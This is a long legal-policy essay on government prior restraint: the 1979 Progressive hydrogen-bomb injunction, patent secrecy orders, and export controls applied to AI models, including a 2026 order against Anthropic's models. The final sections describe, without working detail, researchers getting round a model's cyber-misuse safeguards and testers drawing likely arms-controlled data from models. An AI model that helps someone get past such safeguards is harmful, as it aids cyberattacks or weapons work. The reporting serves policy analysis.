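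The magazine argued that it had no reason to expect any injury from facts that a diligent reader could find in a library. Knoll swore he was "totally convinced" that publication would benefit the United States. His sincerity could not settle the matter, because the Act's test is what a person has reason to believe, whatever he actually believes. Warren found that the defendants had reason to believe that publication would injure the United States or help a foreign nation, but he never explained why a layman should have believed the government's experts over the magazine's.

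The judge had called the statute the "most vital" difference from the 1971 case, but in his formal conclusions he added that he could have granted the injunction without a statute, because the likely harm was so grave.

His fourth premise was that the two possible mistakes were not equally bad. If he wrongly ruled against the magazine, he would seriously infringe its First Amendment rights. If he wrongly ruled against the government, he could "pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all", which no later court or election could reverse. He compared the article to wartime troop movements, the Supreme Court's example in *Near v. Minnesota*, reasoning that modern war could begin without warning.

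Warren's argument has some merit, because a court can later lift an injunction but can't undo publication. But he compared the size of the two harms without estimating how likely the worse one was. Annihilation would outweigh almost any loss of free speech, so the same reasoning would justify suppressing anything with a remote connection to nuclear war. The Supreme Court's heavy presumption against prior restraint was meant to keep judges from deciding cases this way.

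Warren also thought that the magazine would lose little, because the public could debate nuclear policy without the technical details. Morland and Knoll disagreed, arguing that officials used the supposed secret to shut citizens out. The Argonne physicists supported the magazine but had told Day that Morland could criticise secrecy with far less detail. The amount of detail was probably the weakest part of the magazine's case with the judge, who called its campaign "laudable" but saw no need for the diagrams.

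### A last offer of mediation

On 26 March, Warren announced that he was prepared to issue the injunction, but he gave both sides until two o'clock to consider an alternative. He would appoint five mediators with security clearances: two senior weapons scientists, two media representatives, and a lawyer or retired judge as chair. They would have ten days to work out which passages to remove. The Federation of American Scientists had urged an out-of-court settlement, warning that similar disputes could arise over other technologies, such as recombinant DNA.

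The plan failed, and Warren issued an injunction that was, as far as he knew, the first of its kind against an American publication. It covered only the Restricted Data in the article and was to last until a final decision in the case. The magazine could have printed the rest, as the government had proposed from the start, but Knoll, who said that "rights exist only when they can be exercised," saw that as accepting censorship.

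### The reports on the open shelves

In June the magazine asked Warren to lift the injunction, saying that the secret was already out. By then the argument had narrowed to three concepts, which Warren named in his opinion as separate stages, compression and radiation coupling. He explained that in March he had found published information on possibly the first two. His order had rested on the third.

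The magazine had strong new evidence. Two secret weapons reports, UCRL-4725 and UCRL-5280, had been on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library, for several years according to the magazine. The government had meant to declassify only parts of them but released them whole by mistake, and it removed them when it discovered the error. Both sides formally agreed that UCRL-5280 revealed all three concepts and connected them with hydrogen bombs.

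Warren nevertheless held on 15 June that the reports had not entered "the public domain". He relied on *Alfred A. Knopf, Inc. v. Colby*, in which the Fourth Circuit had held that classified information stays out of the public domain until the government officially discloses it. He also cited two decisions allowing the government to protect information it had already released. On this view, an accident in the classification office did not count as an official disclosure.

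*Knopf* fits the facts badly, though it is understandable that a judge would not want a clerk's mistake to declassify information about a warhead. The court in *Knopf* was worried that former officials who had promised secrecy would confirm classified information. Here, the government's own weapons scientists had already confirmed the information in documents available in a library, and the man under the injunction was an outsider who had made no promise of secrecy. *Knopf* also leaves open whether stopping the magazine could still keep the concepts from anyone.

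Warren said he could not tell whether foreign scientists or spies had seen the reports. He resolved that doubt in the government's favour, finding "no showing" that the injunction had become ineffectual. But the Supreme Court had placed the burden of justifying a prior restraint on the government, so the doubt should arguably have helped the magazine.

The magazine also cited recent press articles. Joe Manning of the *Milwaukee Sentinel* had written about the bomb on 30 April and 1 May, using material that he said came from library shelves, and *Fusion* magazine had covered similar ground. Warren dismissed these articles as vague speculation. In his view, they named many ideas that might matter, while only Morland had specified the three that do, accurately and in detail. Government officials noticed that Manning had repeated some of Morland's mistakes and suspected a common source. Manning's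 editor said the two men might simply have used the same public materials.

### How the case collapsed

The magazine appealed to the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago. Both that court and the Supreme Court refused to speed up the case, and three appeals judges did not hear it until 13 September, six months after the first order. By then, according to DeVolpi and colleagues, the government had begun to argue that the First Amendment does not protect technical information at all.

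Meanwhile, Charles Hansen, a 32-year-old computer programmer in California, had been running a contest for hydrogen bomb designs based on public information. He sent the entries to the Energy Department for clearance, and the first one it classified would win. That summer he put his own conclusions into an 18-page letter to Senator Charles Percy. He wanted to show how much an amateur could deduce and to ask why the government had not prosecuted prominent insiders who, he claimed, had given away real secrets. He had not seen Morland's article.

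The letter reached several newspapers, and the Energy Department classified it. On Saturday 15 September the Justice Department got a restraining order against the *Daily Californian*. Again, an order against one newspaper did not stop another, and the next day the Madison *Press Connection* printed the letter, with a diagram and a list of the bomb's main components.

On Monday 17 September the government dropped both cases. Its spokesman, Terrence Adamson, said that Hansen had exposed the three concepts it was trying to protect, according to The Daily Collegian's *Government drops nuclear secrets suit* (1979). He also said that this had harmed the United States by making the knowledge easier for other countries to obtain. The *Chicago Tribune*, which was not known as a liberal newspaper, published Hansen's whole letter on Tuesday.

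Hansen's letter was probably not the only reason the government dropped the case. DeVolpi and colleagues thought the Los Alamos reports had already fatally damaged the case and the letter gave the government a graceful way out. Wellerstein also thinks officials backed down because they might lose. By withdrawing, they kept the born-secret rule intact. But the government also had a respectable reason to stop. Gillette, a reporter who covered the case, thought the letter went far beyond any earlier public disclosure of the bomb's principles, though it gave few engineering details.

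*The Progressive* wanted a decision, but the appeals court dismissed the case without one. In the November issue, *Wrestling with Leviathan* described the magazine's resistance to the government's attempt to "abort a ruling". The same issue carried Morland's article as its cover story, under the title "The H-Bomb Secret: To Know How Is to Ask Why".

The Justice Department then looked for someone to prosecute. Energy Department officials suspected scientists at Argonne and Livermore of leaking, and one source said parts of Hansen's letter resembled the government's secret court papers. Two Argonne physicists with clearances compared the documents and found no resemblance. Some Justice Department lawyers thought any prosecution would be flawed because the government had admitted releasing many of the same secrets by mistake. In September 1980, the department announced that it would not charge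 anyone. The defendants were left with legal bills of about $250,000.

### What the case is worth as precedent

Warren's opinions do not bind other courts because he was a trial judge. His ruling was also preliminary. He decided only that the government would probably win, and the case never went to trial. No appeals court reviewed his reading of the Act or the Constitution. But government lawyers can still cite his orders, because he refused to strike them from the record when the parties settled the remaining disputes in 1980.

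Officials seeking a similar restraint can cite a fairly substantial ruling. A federal judge applied the Atomic Energy Act to a writer and a magazine with no duty of secrecy, treated publication as "communication", and enjoined the article under Section 2280. The columnist Anthony Lewis called the six-month restraint "a dangerous precedent ready for use by other Administrations and other courts".

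Warren enjoined the article after finding that it would do grave harm. He did not hold that the government can suppress information simply because it is born secret. Much of the information defined as Restricted Data would do no such harm, so his reasoning does little to support suppressing it. He also did not decide whether anyone had committed a crime.

Warren's remark that he could have acted without a statute is the part of his opinion most useful for technology outside the Atomic Energy Act. It is also the easiest to discount, because he had a statute and did not need the point, and because the case concerned what he called the most destructive weapon in history. A judge asked to stop an article on a less destructive technology could accept Warren's whole opinion and still refuse.

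The case also gave the government some practical encouragement, because an injunction that might not have survived an appeal still kept the article out of print for half a year and nearly ruined a small magazine. But the injunction could not apply to Hansen, who had no connection with *The Progressive*, and the publicity had helped to provoke his letter.

### What became of the predicted harm

The Secretary of State had sworn that publication would spread hydrogen bombs and "irreparably impair" national security. Wellerstein found in 2008 that no new country had developed a hydrogen bomb during the rest of the Cold War, with the possible exception of Israel. India claimed to have tested one in 1998, and North Korea announced a test in 2017. Bethe had worried most about South Africa and Argentina. South Africa built a few simpler atomic bombs and then dismantled them, and Argentina built none.

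This record counts against the prediction of immediate harm, but it cannot show that the article helped nobody. A weapons programme would not disclose that the article had saved it time, and Hansen's letter and the Los Alamos reports were available too. Wellerstein's explanation is that information was never the main obstacle. A country also needs nuclear material, experience with atomic bombs, trained people and a large industry, and a government that has all of these can probably find the idea for itself.

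Morland also achieved little of what he had hoped. Many of his allies in the anti-nuclear movement thought he had been rash, and a former official of the government's arms control agency later argued that the article had increased neither public scrutiny of nuclear weapons nor pressure for arms control. Morland recalled that when he presented the secret at a press conference, the reporters received it with "polite uninterest".

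## Secrecy orders on patent applications

The Invention Secrecy Act lets the Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) impose secrecy on an inventor by mailing an order. The USPTO doesn't need a judge's approval, whereas the government had to sue *The Progressive* to keep Morland's article out of print. The Act covers every field of technology and applies even to inventors who have never dealt with the government, but only if somebody files a patent application.

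A patent gives an inventor exclusive rights for a limited time. In return, the inventor must explain the invention well enough for a skilled reader to make it, and that explanation worries the military. Congress first let the Patent Office keep inventions secret in 1917, as a wartime measure, and revived the power in 1940. By 1951 a peace treaty with Japan was about to end the wartime orders and release the inventions they covered, so Congress passed a law that also applies in peacetime.

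### From filing to secrecy order

In July 2007 Budimir and Desanka Damnjanovic applied to patent a way of protecting aircraft from heat-seeking missiles by spraying liquid from the back of the plane. Their application went through most of the stages of the process under the Invention Secrecy Act.

Patent Office staff screen every application against lists of sensitive technologies that the defence agencies supply. The current list is secret. The 1971 list included chemical warfare agents, but also solar generators, inflatable boats and any weapons system whose components would bring about "a unique result or results". *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* (Nestor, 2026) reports that a heavily redacted 2009 version has the same main headings. Nestor argues that the government could publish more of the list to warn inventors, since Britain released a similar list in 2008 with few deletions.

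The next step depends on whether the government has a property interest in the invention, for example because a federal employee made it. The U.S. Code's *Secrecy of Certain Inventions and Filing Applications in Foreign Country* sets two tests:

- If the government has a property interest, the head of the interested agency needs only to believe that publication "might" be detrimental to national security. The Commissioner of Patents must then issue the order.
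- If the government has no property interest, the Commissioner must first think that publication might be detrimental, and then show the application to the Defense Department, the Energy Department and other designated defence agencies. The Commissioner must issue an order if the head of one of them concludes that disclosure "would be" detrimental. Officials call these "John Doe" orders.

The Damnjanovics were private inventors, so the second test applied to them. Its wording is stricter, but it still depends on an official's opinion, which the Patent Office cannot overrule. Carone, a Patent Office official, said in Inventors Digest's *Top Secret Patents* that he knew of no time when the office had not followed an agency's recommendation.

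Congress never made clear what counts as a property interest. In 1951 a lawyer for the Atomic Energy Commission asked whether a non-exclusive right under a contract would count as one. In 1980 the House Committee on Government Operations found the question still open. The answer matters to universities and contractors that own their inventions but give the government a licence to use them.

Most secrecy orders cover applications that were already marked as classified when they reached the Patent Office. In fiscal year 1979 the office received 107,409 applications, showed 4,829 of them to defence agencies and issued 243 orders. Of those orders, 200 covered applications that arrived with classification markings, usually because a federal agency or contractor had filed them. The other 43 covered unmarked applications.

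The Damnjanovics received their order in 2009, at least 17 months after they filed. Until then, the Act did not bar them from describing the invention to anyone in the United States.

### What an order forbids

USPTO's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025) describes the three types of secrecy order that the Patent Office issues. The mildest mainly prevents unlawful exports. The owner may still use the technical data in other ways and seek patents in certain friendly countries. The second type requires the owner to treat classified material in the application like any other classified information. The third is a general ban on disclosure for cases that the other two do not fit. Most orders from agencies outside the Defense Department are of this type.

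Anyone who knows about an order and wilfully discloses the invention without permission can face a fine of up to $10,000, two years in prison, or both. The Commissioner can also treat the invention as abandoned, in which case the inventor loses the patent and any claim for compensation. As of 1980, the government had never prosecuted anyone for breaking an order. But it sent FBI agents to the Damnjanovics' house to make sure they understood how serious their order was, according to Financial Advisor's *Congratulations, Your Genius Patent Is Now a Military Secret*.

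An inventor cannot escape a secrecy order by withdrawing the application, because the Patent Office applies the order to the invention itself. But the order does not bind someone who independently makes the same invention and does not know about it.

Inventors could avoid American screening by applying in another country first, so the Act requires those who made an invention in the United States to get a licence to file abroad until six months after they file at home. An American application counts as a request for the licence. If six months pass without a secrecy order, the applicant can file abroad under the Act without a licence. Someone who files abroad unlawfully can lose the right to an American patent and, if the breach was wilful, face the same criminal penalties as for disclosure.

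The licence rule affects far more people than secrecy orders do. The Patent Office expects about 6,900 requests a year for fast-track licences from people who have not yet filed in the United States. It also expects 144 requests for retroactive licences, which it can grant to people who filed abroad by mistake.

### Renewal, appeal and release

An order lasts one year, but the Commissioner must renew it whenever the agency decides that the national interest still requires secrecy. During a war or a declared national emergency, the Act keeps orders in force without annual renewal. The emergency that President Truman declared in December 1950 kept orders in force this way until March 1979. When the agencies then had to review their old orders, they renewed 3,300 of them. In 1980 the NSA was still keeping an application from 1933 secret.

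Secrecy orders can also remain in force after the information they protect is no longer secret. In 1963 the government imposed one on a patent application from Conductron, a Michigan company that made radar-absorbing tiles for the F-111 aircraft. The tiles were also classified, and the Air Force faced a bill of about $650,000 for destroying the scrap. The Air Force declassified the tiles in September 1970, but the secrecy order stayed in force until February 1975.

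An inventor can ask the Patent Office to lift or loosen an order. The office sends the petition to the defence agency for a decision, according to USPTO's *Secrecy and License to Export* (2026). If the agency refuses, the owner can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. Only three appeals reached the Secretary between 1958 and 1980, and the government lifted each order before the Secretary ruled. Appealing may therefore have helped these owners, even though none of them received a ruling.

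The Patent Office now expects about five petitions a year to lift secrecy orders, although more than 6,000 orders are in force. Most owners of the affected applications are government agencies or contractors with little reason to complain. A contractor could even benefit from an order when patents ran for 17 years from the date of grant, because the delay postponed the start of its monopoly.

### How many orders there are

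The newest Patent Office figures are for the fiscal year that ended in September 2024 and come from the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*. The figures for 2017 and 2018 come from the federation's reports for those years.

| Fiscal year | In force at year's end | New orders | Orders lifted | New John Doe orders |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2017 | 5,784 | 132 | 28 | 39 |
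| 2018 | 5,792 | 85 | 77 | 43 |
| 2020 | 5,915 | 45 | 8 | 21 |
| 2021 | 5,976 | 61 | 0 | 29 |
| 2022 | 6,057 | 87 | 6 | 1 |
| 2023 | 6,155 | 125 | 27 | 25 |
| 2024 | 6,471 | 356 | 40 | 0 |

New orders almost tripled in 2024. The Navy requested 168 of them and the Air Force 113. None was a John Doe order, so the increase came almost entirely from inventions with some connection to the government. The number of orders in force grows because agencies renew most old orders and lift very few.

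*National Security and the Suppression of Invention* (2024), a web page that its owner must have updated since, lists 102 new secrecy orders, 30 lifted and 6,543 in force for fiscal year 2025. A video on patent law, *Your patent sucks*, gives the same total and adds that 18 of the new orders were John Doe orders. These second-hand figures are probably right, because adding 102 to the 2024 total and subtracting 30 gives 6,543.

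Few patent applications receive secrecy orders. Court filings in a 2025 labour dispute put the number at about 50 out of 600,000 applications a year, according to IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners’ Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* (2025). That estimate fits 2020 and 2021 but is far too low for 2024. In the same case, a former Commissioner of Patents said that only a few dozen of the roughly 10,000 people in the Commissioner's office worked on secrecy orders.

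### Claims for compensation

The Act entitles inventors to compensation for damage from the order and for any use the government makes of the invention. An inventor can claim compensation from the agency once the Patent Office says it would grant a patent but for the order. If the inventor and the agency cannot agree on a sum, the agency can pay up to 75% of the amount it considers fair, and the inventor can sue for more. The inventor can instead wait until the patent issues and sue directly in the Court of Federal Claims.

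A secrecy order forbids an inventor to show a product to customers, which makes it hard to prove how much the product would have earned. In 1955 David Pelton Moore, an inventor and patent attorney, interested the United Mine Workers in financing a factory for his rubber-based explosive. He applied for a patent, and a secrecy order the next year ended the deal. Defence agencies also considered that an order caused no damage if the government was the only likely customer and had not used the invention.

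The Defense Department told Congress in 1980 that it had received only 29 claims for compensation over secrecy orders since 1945. It had rejected ten and settled eight, five of them after the inventor sued. A House committee called the right to compensation "more illusory than real".

Otto Halpern, who worked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's wartime radar laboratory, did better than most inventors under secrecy orders. He invented a coating that hid objects from radar, and the government kept his patent application secret after the war, partly because German researchers had failed to match his results. Halpern sued while the order was still in force, and in 1958 a federal appeals court in New York held that a judge could try his case in private if there was no serious risk of revealing military secrets. The government lifted the order in 1959 and settled his claim for $305,000.

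The Damnjanovics pursued their claim with the Air Force for five years before they sued in May 2014. They settled for $63,000 in December 2015, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy*.

Some large companies have received more, but not necessarily as compensation for secrecy. In 1961 International Telephone and Telegraph got $1 million for the government's past use of a radar invention, plus annual fees for future use. The Army's lawyers said that secrecy damages were often a small part of such settlements, which mostly paid for use of the patent.

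### The cipher device and the voice scrambler

In 1978, two secrecy orders requested by the NSA drew public attention to the Invention Secrecy Act, during a wider dispute over the agency's attempts to control cryptography research.

George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, designed a cipher device with support from the National Science Foundation. The foundation that handled the university's patents applied to patent the device in October 1977. On 21 April 1978, Davida, the patent foundation and a graduate student received a secrecy order in the post. The order included no reason, duration or instructions for appealing.

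Davida did not know how to obey the secrecy order. He had put some of the material in a grant proposal, and the department's secretary might have sent his technical report to anyone who asked. The order required him to name the people he had sent the report to, which meant involving his colleagues. He also worried that if the design leaked, he would have to prove that he was not responsible.

Davida's chancellor protested, newspapers across the country reported the story, and Davida received notice on 15 June that the order had been lifted. A middle-level employee had made the decision to impose it. Admiral Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, later called the order a well-meaning attempt to "hold the line that had clearly already been passed by". He also said that the NSA would not have considered an order if Davida had simply published in an academic journal.

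At about the same time, Carl Nicolai, William Raike and David Miller received a secrecy order on a cheap voice scrambler for telephones and radios. Nicolai publicly accused the NSA of trying to limit Americans' privacy. The agency's staff disagreed about whether the device was a threat, and Inman said officials handling such cases had to make "a quick, snap decision". The Patent Office lifted the order on 11 October 1978 and granted the patent in February 1980. Inman complained that the inventors had used the affair as advertising, since customers would want a scrambler that had worried the NSA.

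The two orders ended for partly different reasons. Davida's design was already circulating, so secrecy could achieve little. In Nicolai's case, the NSA had doubts about the danger from the start. Publicity helped in both cases, but inventors take a risk by going to the press when their orders forbid any discussion of the invention. Most also don't have a university chancellor to speak up for them.

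### Criticism and constitutional doubts

The House committee objected mainly that an order depends on an opinion nobody outside the agency can review. The classification rules at least required officials to have a reasonable expectation of damage. The Secretary of Defense had also delegated the power far down the ranks, and nobody from the Secretary's office came to the committee's hearing to explain how officials used it. One military service could request an order, but the Army, Navy and Air Force all had to agree before the Patent Office could lift it.

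The committee wanted Congress to justify secrecy orders in peacetime, adopt a more demanding test and consider letting the Commissioner refuse a request. Congress has not added any of these changes to the Act. The Commissioner still "shall" issue the order when an agency head has the required opinion.

A secrecy order is a prior restraint, and a John Doe order bars private people from disclosing ideas that never belonged to the government. In the Pentagon Papers case, the government had to go to court and justify stopping the newspapers, whereas the Invention Secrecy Act leaves the inventor to find a way to bring the case to court. By 1980, no judge had tested the Act against the First Amendment, and the Justice Department declined to tell the committee whether it thought the Act was constitutional.

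A secrecy order continues after an applicant withdraws, so it looks less like a condition on a government benefit and more like a direct ban on speech. This weakens one defence of the Act, that inventors accept the risk when they ask for a patent. Davida could have published his design instead of applying, but he could not have cancelled the order by giving up the patent.

Nestor thinks that some inventions are dangerous enough to justify an order, so the Act as a whole may survive a challenge. She sees a better chance for an individual inventor who can show that the government had no good reason for secrecy. But while the order is in force, the government can argue that a lawsuit would expose state secrets, and after the order ends, it can argue that there is no longer any restraint to challenge.

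The Damnjanovics argued that a secrecy order had violated their right to free speech, but the government lifted it before the judge ruled in September 2015. The judge dismissed the free-speech claim because the injury was in the past. Nestor wants Congress to let inventors bring such claims after an order ends, and to make courts better able to hear them in secret while an order is in force. Halpern's case suggests that a secret hearing is possible, though he sought money rather than the right to speak.

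*Farag v. DTRA* (2007) is weaker evidence against the Invention Secrecy Act than Nestor suggests. Farag had applied to patent a cheap way of enriching uranium, and he sued the Defense and Energy Departments to make them keep it secret after they refused his request. The judge found the threat from someone reading his application "too remote and generalized" for him to bring the case. Nestor thinks this remark casts doubt on all secrecy orders, but the judge was deciding whether Farag himself faced a specific injury, not whether an agency could reasonably fear that an enemy would use an invention.

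### Why the Act misses most AI secrets

The Patent Office has no application to screen when an AI company keeps its model's weights or a training method as a trade secret. The company has good reason to keep a training method secret, because a patent would eventually reveal it to rivals, who could use it in private. If the company wants recognition instead, its researchers can publish a paper, which also doesn't require a patent application.

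Even inventors who want a patent can publish first, because American law lets them apply up to a year after disclosing an invention. Rules that took effect in 2013 extended this protection to public use and sales abroad. Early publication can also stop a rival from patenting the same idea. Nestor argues that these rules have weakened the Invention Secrecy Act, although she accepts that inventors who want patents in other countries usually need to file before they publish.

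The Act could still cover an AI company that applied for a patent on a training method or a new chip. The company could not defeat an order by arguing that its algorithm was unpatentable mathematics, because the agency considers only whether disclosure would harm national security. But the government could probably surprise the industry only once, because other companies would stop filing after the first such order.

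The danger would also have to be to national security. In 2012 the Patent Office asked the public whether the government should withhold patents whose publication might harm the country's economic security. The Act still allows secrecy orders only to protect national security, though an agency could try to argue that losing a lead in AI would threaten both.

A government agency that built a frontier model could apply for patents on the training techniques. Because it would have a property interest, it could obtain a secrecy order under the easier "might" test without persuading another agency. The order would keep the techniques secret while preserving the agency's filing date, and the agency could receive a patent later. The order would add little to the restrictions on federal employees who are already bound by classification rules. An order could be more useful against a contractor that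 had applied to patent its own part of the work, especially if the contractor disputed whether that part was classified.

None of this would stop another company from independently finding the same technique and using or publishing it. If that company applied for a patent, Patent Office staff might notice the similarity to the agency's secret application, and the agency could request a second order. If the company never applied, the Act would give the government no power over it.

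## Export controls on technology and AI models

A company that never applies for a patent may still need the government's permission to share its knowledge with foreigners. The Export Administration Regulations restrict exports of dual-use goods and of the information needed to make or use them. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces the regulations under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. They cover even unclassified information and companies that have never worked for the government. But they do not stop Americans from sharing technology with one another.

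### How the regulations control knowledge

The regulations define "technology" as information necessary to develop, produce or use an item they cover. It can be a blueprint, a manual or an engineer's advice over the telephone. Sending controlled technology out of the country counts as an export, even if nothing physical crosses the border.

Under the deemed export rule, releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. American citizens and permanent residents are not foreign persons. A chip company in Texas may therefore need a licence to show a controlled process to an Indian engineer on a work visa, but not once she has a green card.

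A release happens when a foreign person learns the technology by inspecting an item, or through speech or writing. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, BIS explained in a 2016 rule that a brief look at an item, or potential access that reveals nothing, is not necessarily a release.

The Commerce Control List shows which items need a licence and for which destinations. Each entry has a code, such as 4E091, in which the 4 stands for computers and the E for technology. Items not on the list usually need a licence only if the exporter is sending them to an embargoed country, to a blacklisted buyer or for a forbidden purpose, such as making missiles.

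BIS can also send a company an "is informed" letter, a notice that it now needs a licence for a named item or transaction. The government does not publish these letters. Just Security explained that BIS has used them fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, often before issuing broader public rules.

Anyone who willfully breaks the regulations faces up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine for each violation. The government can impose civil penalties without proving intent.

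### Published information and fundamental research

The regulations do not cover published information. Technology or software counts as published once it is available to the public without restrictions on sharing it further, for instance in a library, at an open conference or on a website. The author does not need a licence to publish, so a private inventor can free her own unclassified discovery from the regulations by posting it online.

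BIS wrote this exclusion and can narrow it. Since 2020, for example, BIS has controlled files that let a 3D printer make a gun, even if someone has already posted them on the internet. Encryption software, which led to several lawsuits in the 1990s, also has special rules.

Another exclusion covers technology that arises from fundamental research in science, engineering or mathematics, if the researchers intend to publish it and have not accepted restrictions for commercial or national security reasons. Unlike President Reagan's 1985 directive, this exclusion also covers private research. University professors and company scientists can therefore discuss research that meets these conditions with foreign students or colleagues without a licence.

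These exclusions favour openness, which is awkward for AI companies. If BIS controlled a training method, a company that kept it as a trade secret would need a licence to explain it to some of its own staff, but could explain it to anyone after publishing it.

The State Department controls weapons and related "technical data" under separate rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations. These are stricter in several ways. They exempt public information only if it was released through certain channels, such as bookshops, libraries and university research. They take account of every country where a foreign person has held citizenship. They also control services, such as training a foreign army to use a weapon. A general-purpose AI model is not on the State Department's list of weapons, though some of its answers may contain technical data.

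### The short-lived control on model weights

In its last days, the Biden administration put AI model weights on the Commerce Control List for the first time. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created entry 4E091 for the weights of advanced closed models in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS chose to control the weights because a model's architecture is often public or fairly easy to work out, and because a thief can instantly send copies of the weights anywhere.

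The rule required a licence to export these weights to any country, with an exception for companies based in the United States and 18 allies. It applied to models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. It exempted open models, as well as closed models less powerful than the best open ones, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm. The control would therefore have covered fewer closed models as open ones improved. The rule placed no new restrictions on using a model through an app or an API, which lets other software send requests to the model.

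Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply. On 13 May the Commerce Department, now under President Trump, announced that it would not enforce the rule. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) found that the department had only announced a rescission, though several commentators describe the rule as rescinded. In May 2026 the rule, including its control on model weights, was unenforced but still in the Code of Federal Regulations, and the department had taken none of the steps needed to remove it.

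### The order to Anthropic

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 was for the public and had safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to selected organisations for defensive security work. The government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release, according to a person close to the company quoted in the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

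Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it (Rasser, 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*). At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

From then on, Anthropic needed a licence to export or transfer either model to "any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to the text quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement had no end date, and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

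Lutnick cited two provisions:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the U.S. Code allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.
- Section 744.22(b) of the regulations lets BIS require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

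The letter barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using the models. It did not restrict Americans, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone that evening.

### The dispute over the danger

David Sacks, formerly President Trump's chief adviser on AI, defended the order. He said that the bypass allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model.

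Anthropic gave a very different account in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, which essentially meant asking the model to read some software and fix its flaws. According to the company, the flaws the model found were minor and already known, and other public models could find them too. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would stop almost all new releases, because no developer can make its safeguards perfect.

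Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (30 June 2026) that, in one case, Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Every other model the company tested could write the same code, including its own smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

If Anthropic's comparison is right, cutting off Fable 5 did little to keep this ability from foreign intelligence services. But the company was testing its own product, and the comparison covered only what Amazon had reported, not what a determined attacker might have achieved with the same method. The government did not make its case public. S&P Global (2026) reported that the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House hearing in July that the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call". He said that another part of the Commerce Department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation,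 carried out such assessments.

Some observers suspected that the June order was retaliation. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company sought limits on military use of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order. The government also reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities, which is a reason to doubt the official explanation. However, the Pentagon dispute does not show why Lutnick acted.

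### Approved partners and withdrawal

On 26 June Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again, according to Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*. He listed them in an annex to his letter. Foreign employees of Anthropic and these partners could use the model without a licence, as Reddie (2026) noted in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*. Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, stayed restricted because Anthropic offered it to the general public.

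Anthropic meanwhile trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. It also blocked harmless programming requests more often. Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June, and both models were available again the next day.

He did so after Anthropic agreed to conditions that included proactively detecting and addressing security risks, DW reported. Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models, report serious bypasses quickly, and provide computing power for government research. Executive Order 14409, signed ten days before the letter, had called only for voluntary cooperation of this kind.

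The letter also seems to have influenced other companies. At the administration's request, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not cooperate. A developer that expects such a letter may submit to a voluntary review even if it thinks the letter would be illegal, because a few weeks offline could cost more than the review.

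### Did the Commerce Department have the authority?

Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thinks the order had a plausible legal basis. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), he argues that this basis depends on whether the government was trying to control the model's weights, its answers or any use of it.

The government's case is strongest for controlling a model's weights, because the weights are the technology itself. But users of a closed model never receive them, so a control on weights would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees. Rozenshtein warns that such a control could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem and, in the long run, drive away foreign talent.

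The deemed export rule might not cover model weights, however. It excludes object code, the version of a program that a computer runs. If a court decided that weights were more like object code than technology, Anthropic could show them to foreign staff in California without a licence, though sending them abroad would still be an export. BIS would presumably resist that reading, since it classed weights as technology in the Diffusion Rule.

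Export rules treat information necessary to develop or use a controlled item as technology, whether a person or a model wrote it. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* describes tests by the Law Reform Institute on models from four leading American developers. Using straightforward questions, the testers got every model to produce information that the arms regulations probably control, in at least one category of weapon. They did not build anything to check whether the answers were accurate.

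The exclusion for published information would not protect every answer, because a model can combine public facts into something nobody has published. Judge Warren accepted a similar argument about Morland's article on the hydrogen bomb. But Lutnick restricted two whole models rather than dangerous types of answer, and he did not identify any controlled item that their answers would help build. To justify a total ban, the department would have to show that Anthropic's filters were too weak to block the dangerous answers.

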